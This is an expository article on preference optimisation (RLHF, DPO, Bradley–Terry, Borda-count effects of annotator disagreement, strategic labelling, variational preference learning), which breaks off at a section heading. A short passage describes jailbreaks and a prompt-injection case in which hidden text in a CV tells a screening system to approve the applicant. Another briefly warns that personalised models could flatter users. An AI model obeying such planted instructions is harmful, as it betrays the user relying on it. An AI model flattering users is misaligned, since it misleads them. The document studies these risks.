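# Preference optimisation for diverse user intentions and adversarial prompts in language models

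## What do reward models and direct preference optimisation assume about users?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on people's choices between responses. A language model is a neural network that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. If it has learned only from web pages, it will continue a prompt but may not help the person who typed it. Developers therefore show people two responses to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to produce more text like the preferred response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate model to score responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) omits this scoring model. Both methods usually build on a statistical model of paired comparisons that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952, and both inherit the assumptions that all users want the same thing and that the prompt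 is enough to tell what that is.

Often both of these assumptions are false. Research on pluralistic alignment, which tries to serve people with different preferences instead of one average preference, addresses the first problem, and work on unclear and deceptive prompts addresses the second. Following a single choice through the mathematics shows where the assumptions enter.

### From one choice to a reward

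In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give an example of annotators disagreeing about length. Someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses style and other factors in 356 words, while the other answers in 53 words that it depends on the recipient's taste. Suppose one annotator picks the short answer. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up a preference pair. Write x for the prompt, y_w for the winning response and y_l for the losing one.

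The Bradley–Terry model attaches a hidden number to every response, its reward r(x, y), and turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a difference of 0.8 gives 69%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%.

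Nobody observes the rewards, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one score instead of text. For each pair, training lowers the loss

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

If the reward model scores the short necklace answer 1.2 and the long one 0.4, the loss is 0.37. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes them back towards the labelled order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. A preference pair therefore cannot show whether both responses were excellent or both useless.

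To train OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses at a time. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and the reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts.

### From the reward to a trained model

The language model in training goes by the name of policy, written π(y | x): the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

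average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The reference model π_ref is the fixed starting point. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over the policy's responses; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The positive number β sets the price of moving away. Without that price the policy could wander off to text unlike anything the reward model learned from, where high scores mean little, or settle on a single high-scoring answer. Developers usually pursue this objective by trial and error, with a reinforcement-learning algorithm: the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely.

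Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the trial and error by solving the objective on paper. For a given prompt, maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average of

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y) / β

Now define a new policy that takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

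Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses, so the probabilities add up to 1. The quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π_r) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is π_r.

The formula is of little direct use, because summing over every possible response is hopelessly expensive. But it also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

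r(x, y) = β log( π_r(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with Z(x) cancels. What remains is a reward that can be read off the policy itself, r̂(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). Putting it into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l) )

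In this invented example, β is 0.1, the paper's default. The reference model gives the short necklace answer a log-probability of −80 and the long one −400. After some training, the policy gives them −77 and −402. Multiplying the changes, +3 and −2, by β gives implicit rewards of 0.3 and −0.2. The margin m between them is 0.5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5) = 0.47. Before training, the policy and the reference model gave the same log-probabilities, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69.

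Each update raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, with a strength of β · σ(−m). The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the policy's implicit rewards still assign to the opposite label, and it shrinks as the margin grows:

| Margin m | Probability of the observed label | Loss | Gradient weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
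| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Training thus focuses on the pairs that the policy still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate. With the weight, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge and models of at most six billion parameters. However, the weight depends only on the margin, so a careless click affects the policy as strongly as a minority's settled preference with the same margin.

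### What the formulas leave out

In standard methods, the reward r(x, y) depends on the prompt x and the response y, but not on the user. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write a personalised reward as r(x, y, u), where u is the user. If most people prefer the short necklace answer and a minority prefers the long one, no single r can rank the pair both ways. Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of DPO in *A-IPO*. Changing the loss alone does not solve this. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), the DPO variants IPO, KTO, SimPO and ORPO all keep the single reward.

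Some evidence suggests that people share many preferences. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%, a small drop. But this is weak evidence about the rest of the world, because everyone in the experiment had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, and most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

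The second assumption is that annotators disagree only by chance. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 69% probability that one response is preferred implies that 31% of labels will favour the other, as if every annotator had the same rewards in mind and sometimes made a mistake. Disagreement on that scale is normal. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three major projects. Much of the disagreement does not seem to come from mistakes. Zhang and colleagues found opposed preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2, whose makers had left high-disagreement samples out of their original release. They read a sample of these disagreements by hand and traced most of them to things like length, technical depth or an unclear task. Errors played a part in 14% of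 the sampled MultiPref cases and 24% of those from HelpSteer2. The coders agreed only moderately on the causes, so these shares are approximate.

If the labels on the necklace pair split evenly, every annotator may be wavering, half may always want the short answer and half the long one, or nobody may see a difference and the form forced a choice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that one-off anonymous labels look identical in all three cases, however many are collected. Asking the same people twice exposes a stable split, because their answers repeat, and a "neither" button exposes forced choices. Standard datasets seldom include both repeat labels and a "neither" option, and Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled only once to save money.

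A third assumption is that the prompt contains all the relevant context. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a labelling process in which a user has an intent, meaning what they want from this particular prompt, and writes a prompt that expresses part of it. An annotator then reads the prompt, guesses the intent, and judges the responses against that guess. The right answer to a medical question may depend on whether a doctor is asking, but the preference pair records neither who was asking nor what the annotator guessed. Researchers use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a person's label but is not available to the model that learns from it. InstructGPT's contractors were told to infer the user's intent and to skip tasks that were very unclear, which kept some of the most ambiguous prompts out of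 the data.

Finally, neither loss represents whether a prompt is honest. Both average over the prompts in the training set, and an attacker can write one unlike any of them. Developers can include pairs in which a refusal is preferred, and the model will learn from them. For InstructGPT, contractors instead put helpfulness first during training when a request was potentially harmful, although they put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

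### Three things the model does not know

"Hidden context" covers at least three separate unknowns, and papers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

One unknown is what the user means by a particular prompt. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg may want it soft or hard. The same person may want it soft at breakfast and hard for a salad, so even a model that knows them well would need to ask a single follow-up question to find out which they want.

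Another is what this user generally prefers. A person who likes the 53-word necklace answer probably likes short answers about train times and tax forms too. A few of the user's earlier choices would be more informative here than a follow-up question about the necklace.

Groups of users may also prefer different answers to the same question. Among people who want Schrödinger's cat explained, beginners may favour an everyday picture and physics students the technical version. A developer with anonymous preference labels may not know how large each group is or which group each label came from. The groups' sizes and preferences are facts about the population, and a developer can learn them without knowing which group any particular user belongs to.

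Each unknown is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model infers from data. The variable can belong to a prompt, a person or a dataset, though these cases overlap. Xie and colleagues point out that pooling similar users helps when one person has given too little feedback to learn from, and that a shared preference can last only as long as a shared purpose, as it does among users of a therapy chatbot.

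### Unclear prompts and hostile ones

An ambiguous prompt, like the question about the egg, has several plausible honest readings that call for different responses. An adversarial prompt is designed to make the model act against its training or its user. Adversarial prompts have two main forms, which are easy to confuse because both end with the model doing something it should not.

In a jailbreak, the user is the adversary and disguises a request for content that the model is trained to withhold. In a prompt injection, the attack is in material that the model reads for the user, who may be innocent. The Record gives the example of a recruiter's system that screens CVs. An applicant hides text in a CV telling the system to approve the application, and the system may follow that instruction instead of treating it as part of the CV.

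With an ambiguous prompt, the model should ask what the user means or cover both readings. With a jailbreak, it should withhold the harmful part, however the request is worded. With an injection, it should ignore the planted instruction and continue the user's task, since refusing to read the CV would fail the recruiter. Treating every prompt with suspicion leads to over-refusal, where the model declines harmless requests because they look harmful. In one MultiPref prompt, the user asks for concepts for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refused and the other complied, and annotators disagreed about which was better.

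Screening for harmful content does not reliably stop injections either, since a sentence recommending a candidate for interview is harmless in itself and is a problem only because of who wrote it. Language models have no built-in way to track who wrote what. An official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, explained that inside the model there is no separation between data and instructions, only a next token to predict. Preference pairs don't record authorship either, because x is a single block of text. Training can make a model better at telling the parts apart, but NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* treats injection as a lasting risk that developers have to limit through the design of the system around the model.

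## What does a single reward function learn when people disagree?

When annotators disagree, a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks responses by how often they beat the alternatives, averaged over everyone's labels. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. It favours responses that few people rank low, and gives little or no weight to how much anyone cares about the outcome.

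### Why training produces a Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, put every cause of disagreement into one variable. A response a has a utility u(a, z), which is how good it is given a hidden context z. The hidden context may be who is labelling, which instructions they followed, what day it is or a momentary lapse of attention. It changes from label to label, and the annotator picks whichever response has the higher utility at that moment. The share of labels that favour a over b is then

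p(a, b) = probability, over z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z)

with ties counting as half. Since z is missing from the data, these shares are all that a reward model has to learn from.

The Borda count B(a) is the average of p(a, b) over the other responses b. The theorem is that after training, r(a) > r(b) exactly when B(a) > B(b).

The proof is short. Training ends when no small change to any score would lower the loss. For response a, the slope of the loss is the sum, over the other responses b, of

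σ( r(a) − r(b) ) − p(a, b)

The first term is the win rate that the model predicts, and the second is the win rate in the data. When the sum is zero, the predicted average equals the observed average, which is the Borda count. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate against any opponent, so the order of the scores must match the order of the Borda counts. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the key identity to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

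An example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has five people choosing a colour. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all their comparisons gives rewards of about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green:

| Comparison | Share of labels | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
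| Red beats blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue beats green | 60% | 78% |
| Red beats green | 100% | 82% |

Every individual prediction is wrong, but each option's average win rate is right. In both columns, red wins 70% of its comparisons, blue 60% and green 20%. Red ranks first because everyone prefers it to green, even though most of the group prefers blue to red.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a score for each response that can be adjusted independently. In a real reward model the scores share parameters, so raising one changes others, which can make the learned ranking worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for reward models that are linear in a fixed set of features. In some constructed cases, the trained model scores one response above another that every annotator prefers.

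### A grant that most users do not need

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose that 80% of users are well off and find the information a mild nuisance, while the other 20% need it badly:

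| Users | Share | Utility with grant information | Utility without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well off | 80% | 0 | 1 |
| Low income | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Average | | 2 | 0.8 |

Users benefit more on average when the response includes the information (2) than when it leaves it out (0.8), but the response that leaves it out wins four of every five comparisons. The reward model fits these comparisons by scoring that response higher by log 4, or about 1.39.

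Optimising the policy then magnifies the difference. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of leaving out the grant by exp(1.39 / 0.1), or roughly a million. A chatbot that initially mentioned the grant in half of its answers would end up mentioning it in about one answer in a million.

Preference learning doesn't always side with the majority, as the colours show. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a case where the majority and average utility both favour one response, but the reward model ranks another higher. Response a has a utility of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest. Response b has a utility of 3 for 90% and 1 for the others, and response c has a utility of 2 for everyone. Response a has the highest average utility, 6 against 2.8 for b and 2 for c, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. Yet b gets the higher reward because 90% of people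 prefer it to c and 40% prefer it to a, so it wins 65% of its comparisons overall, against 60% for a.

The Borda count effectively replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all responses, then averages the percentiles across people. A benefit of 10 to the low-income student therefore counts no more than a benefit of 1, because the grant information ranks first out of two either way.

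### How much comparisons can reveal

The learned ranking sometimes matches the ranking by average utility. A person's utility for a response is the population average plus a personal deviation. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree if the deviations are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response, given a technical condition that normal and uniform distributions satisfy. Of two responses, the one with the higher average is then more likely to be preferred to any given alternative. Deviations caused by slips of attention might meet these conditions. Those in the grant example do not, because utilities for including the grant range from 2 below their average to 8 above it, while utilities for leaving it out stay within 0.8 of theirs.

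Outside such cases, the data may not contain enough information to determine which response is better on average. Suppose everyone values response a at 0, while half the population values b at 3 and the other half at −1, so b is better by 1 on average. In a second population, everyone again values a at 0, but half value b at 1 and half at −3, so b is worse by 1 on average. Comparisons split evenly in both populations. Any algorithm given only these labels must produce the same ranking for both, and will be wrong about one of them.

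Noise in people's choices helps up to a point, because people choose more consistently when they care more. If each user in the college example chose according to their own Bradley–Terry model, well-off users would leave the grant out 73% of the time and low-income users would almost never do so. Omission would then win about 58% of comparisons instead of 80%. But if the grant were worth 100 to low-income students instead of 10, these figures would hardly change, because those students already choose to include it nearly every time and the logistic function is almost flat in that range.

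Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much average utility can be lost by fitting a single reward function to people who disagree. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model, with utility differences multiplied by a number s. The larger s is, the more reliably people pick what they prefer. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, calculated for the population where this ratio is largest.

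If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

which is about 2.5 for s = 5 and 5 for s = 10. The proof uses a population in which a small minority cares a great deal. With s = 5, let 1% of users value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, and let the other 99% value the special response at 0 and every alternative at 0.004. All comparisons then come out at almost exactly 50%, so nothing in the data distinguishes the special response, although its average utility is about 2.5 times that of the others.

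RLHF does worse than this minimum. Without the penalty for leaving the reference model, its distortion is at least about s when s is large, and at most the square of the expression above, or about 6.4 for s = 5. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially in s. This can happen when a large majority love response c, slightly like a and have no use for b, while a tiny minority want only b, and nearly all the comparisons involve c. If the minority is just large enough, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher reward than a. If the reference model also hardly ever writes c, the penalty keeps the policy mostly to a and b, and it favours b, which almost nobody wants.

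That example depends on annotators comparing responses very different from those the reference model tends to write. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can perform when the compared responses match the reference model's. They show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the minimum. It replaces the single score with a search for a policy whose responses are preferred at least half the time over those of any other permitted policy.

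### Why annotators may gain by misreporting

Under the Borda count, a voter can help a favourite by ranking its closest rival last. In the colour example, red wins 7 comparisons, blue 6 and green 2. If two of the three people who like blue best claim to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 wins, green rises to 4, and blue wins with the same 6 as before.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) finds the same weakness in methods designed for labellers with different preferences. With one of these methods, a single dishonest labeller can make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that makes no difference to anyone.

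Under a strategyproof method, nobody can gain by lying. But Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any such method can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable average utility. They build on a classic theorem of voting theory, which shows that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Their compromise fits a separate reward function for each labeller and takes the median of the parameters, since one extreme report cannot move a median far. Under some further assumptions, what a labeller can gain by lying shrinks as the data grow.

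*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about standard RLHF. In its model, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule if labellers can misreport only which response they prefer, and not how strongly. This result must depend on other features of the model, because the two blue supporters misreported only which response they preferred and still changed the result in their favour. To do so, they needed some idea of how the others would vote and a reason to care about the result. Contractors paid by the hour may lack both, but activists rating a public chatbot could have them.

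### What carries over to DPO

The theorem applies to DPO too, with the implicit reward in place of r. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with enough data, the higher a response's Borda count, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the reference model. A policy that maximised average utility would instead raise a response's probability more the higher its average reward across users.

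DPO treats the average of people's choice probabilities as if it were the choice probability of an average person. This works reasonably well when people's rewards are similar and badly when they differ widely. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels, even if people choose noisily. What a developer can recover depends on how much information the data include about who gave each label.

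The easiest improvement is to record which labels come from the same person. In the college example, 80% of labels favour leaving the grant out. If every user had an 80% chance of favouring omission each time they were asked, 64% of users asked twice would favour it both times (0.8 × 0.8). If instead 80% of users always favoured omission and the rest never did, the figure would be 80%. The excess over 64% measures how much users' rewards differ. Shirali and colleagues train a model to estimate this variance from pairs of labels by the same person, and use it to add an approximate correction to DPO's predicted probabilities. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

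With a label from every type of user on every pair, a direct method can find the policy that is best on average. The trick is to train only on pairs where all the types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that one user picks a over b are exp(Δ), where Δ is that user's reward difference. Multiplying the odds of all the types gives

P(all choose a) / P(all choose b) = exp( sum of the Δs )

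and the sum is the average reward difference times the number of types. For instance, take two equally common types, one preferring the grant information by 10 and the other preferring to leave it out by 1. They agree on only about 27% of occasions, but when they do, they choose the grant information by about 8,000 to 1.

This method requires the developer to discard every pair on which people disagree, 73% of the labelled pairs in this instance. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this direct kind that reliably finds the best policy must ignore these pairs. A developer who wants to use all the data can train one reward model per type, average their scores, relabel the pairs accordingly and then run DPO, but this requires training and storing several models.

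They also tested the agreement-only loss on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, with three simulated types of user who liked long, short or medium-length texts. The ordinary reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in line with the average reward, and DPO ranked 67.4% that way. Training on unanimous labels raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%. Both gains are a modest 4.3 points, much smaller than the original 22.2-point gap between DPO and the reward model. The setup also favoured the method, since the simulated users relabelled each pair until they agreed.

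Some developers may not want to maximise the average. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about fairness would choose the first. Developers cannot distinguish the two responses from one comparison per annotator, but two per annotator are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population, under mild assumptions. Methods that infer a user's type as a latent variable rely on having more than one comparison per annotator.

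### Candidate responses that are too alike

A Borda count also depends on which alternatives are included. In the colour example, red ranks above blue only because of its wins over green. If green makes up less than a fifth of the responses that annotators see, blue comes first. Collecting more labels would not help, because the problem lies in the choice of responses to compare.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often this matters, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each group's rewards from its answers, computed the Borda ranking with all options equally common, and then varied how common each option was. The ranking could change for 306 questions, and the top answer for 136. For half of those 306 questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking. Most rankings were stable, but about a fifth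 depended on how often each option was sampled, a choice developers may not realise they are making.

People can't choose a reply that the model never offers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, the preference data will not show this difference.

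Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a nationally representative sample in each country. Participants saw everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and chose among four responses. For the main analysis, three of these were designed to express different values, with one at each end of a scale and one balanced between them. One scale ran from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. People in every country varied widely on both scales. The researchers also had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values, as did only 41% of the participants' preferences.

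The usual way to collect candidate responses is to sample several independently from a model, with some randomness in the choice of words. Only 15% of sets of four included a response expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Increasing the randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the words more than the values.

The remedy is to ask one model for four responses at once and tell it to make them represent diverse values. The researchers call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. This method raised coverage to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, though the instruction didn't mention either.

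They next trained models towards each of the four values. With independently sampled candidates, even from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about as often as chance. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, they won around 70–90% of the time. DPO was among the methods tested, so the failure came from the candidates and not from the training algorithm alone. OpenAI's GPT-4o both labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn a consistent preference from negatively correlated candidates, but it is weaker evidence of how well the trained models would please people.

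The resulting dataset, Community Alignment, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. It records who made each comparison, with a median of 67 per person, and at least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts. Anonymous datasets lack these repeated and overlapping labels. However, collecting preferences over more varied candidate responses does not determine how to combine those preferences. A single reward function trained on these data would still rank responses by Borda count, only over a wider range of responses.

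### When one shared reward is good enough

If most disagreement is noise that affects all responses alike, a single reward function still ranks the responses correctly. The InstructGPT reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose labels were not used in training almost as well as the choices of those whose labels were. This suggests that disagreement in many ordinary comparisons is mostly noise of this kind, at least among similar annotators.

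According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), the Borda count favours consensus candidates and smooths over sharp disagreement. Avoiding responses that some group detests is sensible for a model that has to give everyone the same answer. Critics reply that it produces bland answers. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, one type of user strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, but DPO ranks medium first. With the rewards in the example, though, a medium summary wins only about 50.3% of its comparisons.

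Maximising average utility is also risky, because the calculation that favours the grant would equally favour a harmful response that a fanatical 20% valued at 10. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They suggest that developers first use distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of scores instead of one, to find out where hidden context matters.

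Developers can also deliberately choose a different voting rule, using the loss functions that An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design for different rules in *Differential Voting*. Some developers change the rule unintentionally. Halpern and colleagues point out that many reduce the labels on each pair to a majority verdict before training, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. Blue would then win the colour example. But majority preferences can form a cycle, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and no set of scores can reproduce that. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a finding that, for general preferences, such cycles become almost certain as the number of annotators grows.

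Shirali and colleagues consider a shared policy appropriate where the model cannot tell its users apart, or where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised answers may narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe. Serving a minority also does not always require a separate answer. The college chatbot could mention the grant to everyone, with little inconvenience to students who don't need it, if its developer knew how much the information would help those who do.

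## How can a reward model infer what one user prefers?

A reward model can personalise its scores if it receives a few of the user's earlier choices. The methods in this section store what they learn from those choices as a vector, a set of mixing weights, or a small change to the reward model itself.

### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, treat a user's preferences as a latent variable z, a vector of 512 or 1,024 numbers in their language experiments. The reward becomes r(x, y, z), and the Bradley–Terry model applies separately for each value of z:

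P(y_w beats y_l | x, z) = σ( r(x, y_w, z) − r(x, y_l, z) )

Nobody observes z. Variational preference learning (VPL) therefore trains two networks together, an encoder that estimates z and a reward network that uses it:

1. A language model converts each of the user's past comparisons into two embeddings, which are vectors summarising the prompt with each response.
2. The encoder combines these comparisons and outputs a mean and a variance for every component of z. Together they define a normal distribution q(z), which should be wide when the labels are few or contradictory.
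3. The training program draws a z from q and attaches it to the embedding of a new response, and the reward network outputs a score.
4. The loss on another comparison by the same user then adjusts both networks.

VPL needs the same data as an ordinary reward model, plus a record of which labels came from the same person.

Training should make each user's labels as probable as possible. Write D for one user's labels and p(z) for the prior, the distribution of z before any labels arrive, usually a standard normal. The probability of the labels is an average over all possible values of z:

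log p(D) = log ∫ p(D | z) p(z) dz

This integral covers hundreds of dimensions, and most values of z explain the labels badly, so computing it directly is impractical. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) turns it into an average over the encoder's own guesses:

log p(D) = log ( average over q of p(D | z) · p(z) / q(z) )

Because the logarithm curves downwards, the log of an average is never less than the average of the logs. Hence

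log p(D) ≥ average over q of log p(D | z) − KL( q ‖ p )

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, and VPL trains both networks to increase it. The first term grows as the model predicts the user's choices better. The second term penalises divergence of q from the prior, which discourages the encoder from inferring too much from a few labels. The two sides are equal when q is the true posterior given the labels.

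### Two users, one wanting detail and one brevity

Suppose that half of all users always choose the detailed response and half always choose the brief one. A model trained on their pooled choices, without the user's type, can do no better than predict 50%, for a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69 per comparison, however much data it has. A model that is given the user's type and assigns the right choice a 90% probability has a loss of −log 0.9 = 0.11. To reach 90%, it must score the detailed response about 2.2 higher than the brief one for users who prefer detail, and about 2.2 lower for the others.

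Knowing the type has a price in the lower bound. If z can take only two values and the prior gives each a 50% chance, being certain of one costs log 2 = 0.69. The model pays this once per user, while the better predictions save 0.59 on every comparison:

| Comparisons by one user | Total loss, pooled model | Total loss plus KL charge, model with known type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
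| 8 | 5.55 | 1.54 |

With one comparison per person the latent variable does not pay for itself, but with two it does.

The encoder must also identify the user's type accurately, because a model that assigns 90% probability to the wrong choice has a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.30. A model this confident has a lower average loss than the pooled model only if the encoder identifies the type correctly more than about 73% of the time.

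### Keeping users' rewards on one scale

When a user's choices are perfectly consistent, doubling all the reward differences lowers the loss a little further without changing the ranking. The learned rewards may therefore range from 0 to 1 for one value of z and from 0 to 50 for another, though neither range measures how much the user cares. The model can still predict choices, but the difference in scale is a problem when developers train one policy for all users. In RLHF, a range of 50 would far outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference model, while a range of 1 might hardly change the policy.

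Poddar and colleagues replace the raw reward for a response with the average probability that the user would prefer it to others in a comparison set. This score, which always lies between 0 and 1, is the user's own Borda count. It is averaged over responses but not over people, so a majority cannot outvote the user. In a simulated maze where users wanted an agent to reach different places, policies trained on these rescaled rewards succeeded more often than those trained on raw rewards.

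### VPL's language experiments

All the users in these experiments were simulated. For a dataset called Pets, GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. Two simulated users both ranked birds first and rabbits last, but one preferred dogs to cats and the other preferred cats to dogs. The encoder received one to four of a user's earlier choices, all between a dog and a cat, so a single choice was enough to identify the user.

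The other datasets came from UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 response pairs with separate scores for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. Each artificial user always preferred the response with the higher score on one attribute. The two-user version pitted helpfulness against honesty, with eight earlier choices for the encoder, and the four-user version used all the attributes, with two to eight. Poddar and colleagues compared VPL with a standard Bradley–Terry reward model and with distributional preference learning, which does not identify the user either. The figures are the percentage of test choices predicted correctly:

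| Dataset and language model | Standard | Distributional | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, disputed pairs only (GPT-2) | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| Pets, all pairs (GPT-2) | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two users (GPT-2) | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, two users (Llama 2 7B) | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
| UltraFeedback, four users (GPT-2) | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

The two-user experiment repeats the toy example above with real text. Poddar and colleagues kept only the roughly 4,000 pairs on which the two users disagreed, so a pooled model could not do better than chance. The gain of 25 points or more shows that VPL can tell two conflicting users apart, but not how much it would help with users who agree on most things. When all the labels came from one artificial user who cared about honesty, VPL scored 77.2% and the standard model 77.0%.

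The test was also easier than inferring an unfamiliar user's preferences, because the same two or four rules generated the training and test labels, and the user's earlier choices came from a fixed pool of questions (100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama), much like a sign-up survey. VPL still beat the other methods when a quarter of the user's survey answers were flipped. When half were flipped, the answers carried no information, and VPL performed only as well as the standard model. The experiments measured only the reward model's predictions and did not train a language model on the personalised rewards.

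An encoder that outputs a distribution can also help choose the survey questions. In the simulated control tasks, asking the questions expected to reveal the most about z matched the performance of asking random questions, while needing half as many.

A personalised reward will reflect a malicious user's preferences just as it does anyone else's, because z represents what a person prefers, not whether the model should provide it. Poddar and colleagues warn that personalised models could flatter users or align with adversarial ones, and suggest that developers list topics on which the model should not personalise.

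### When the model ignores the latent

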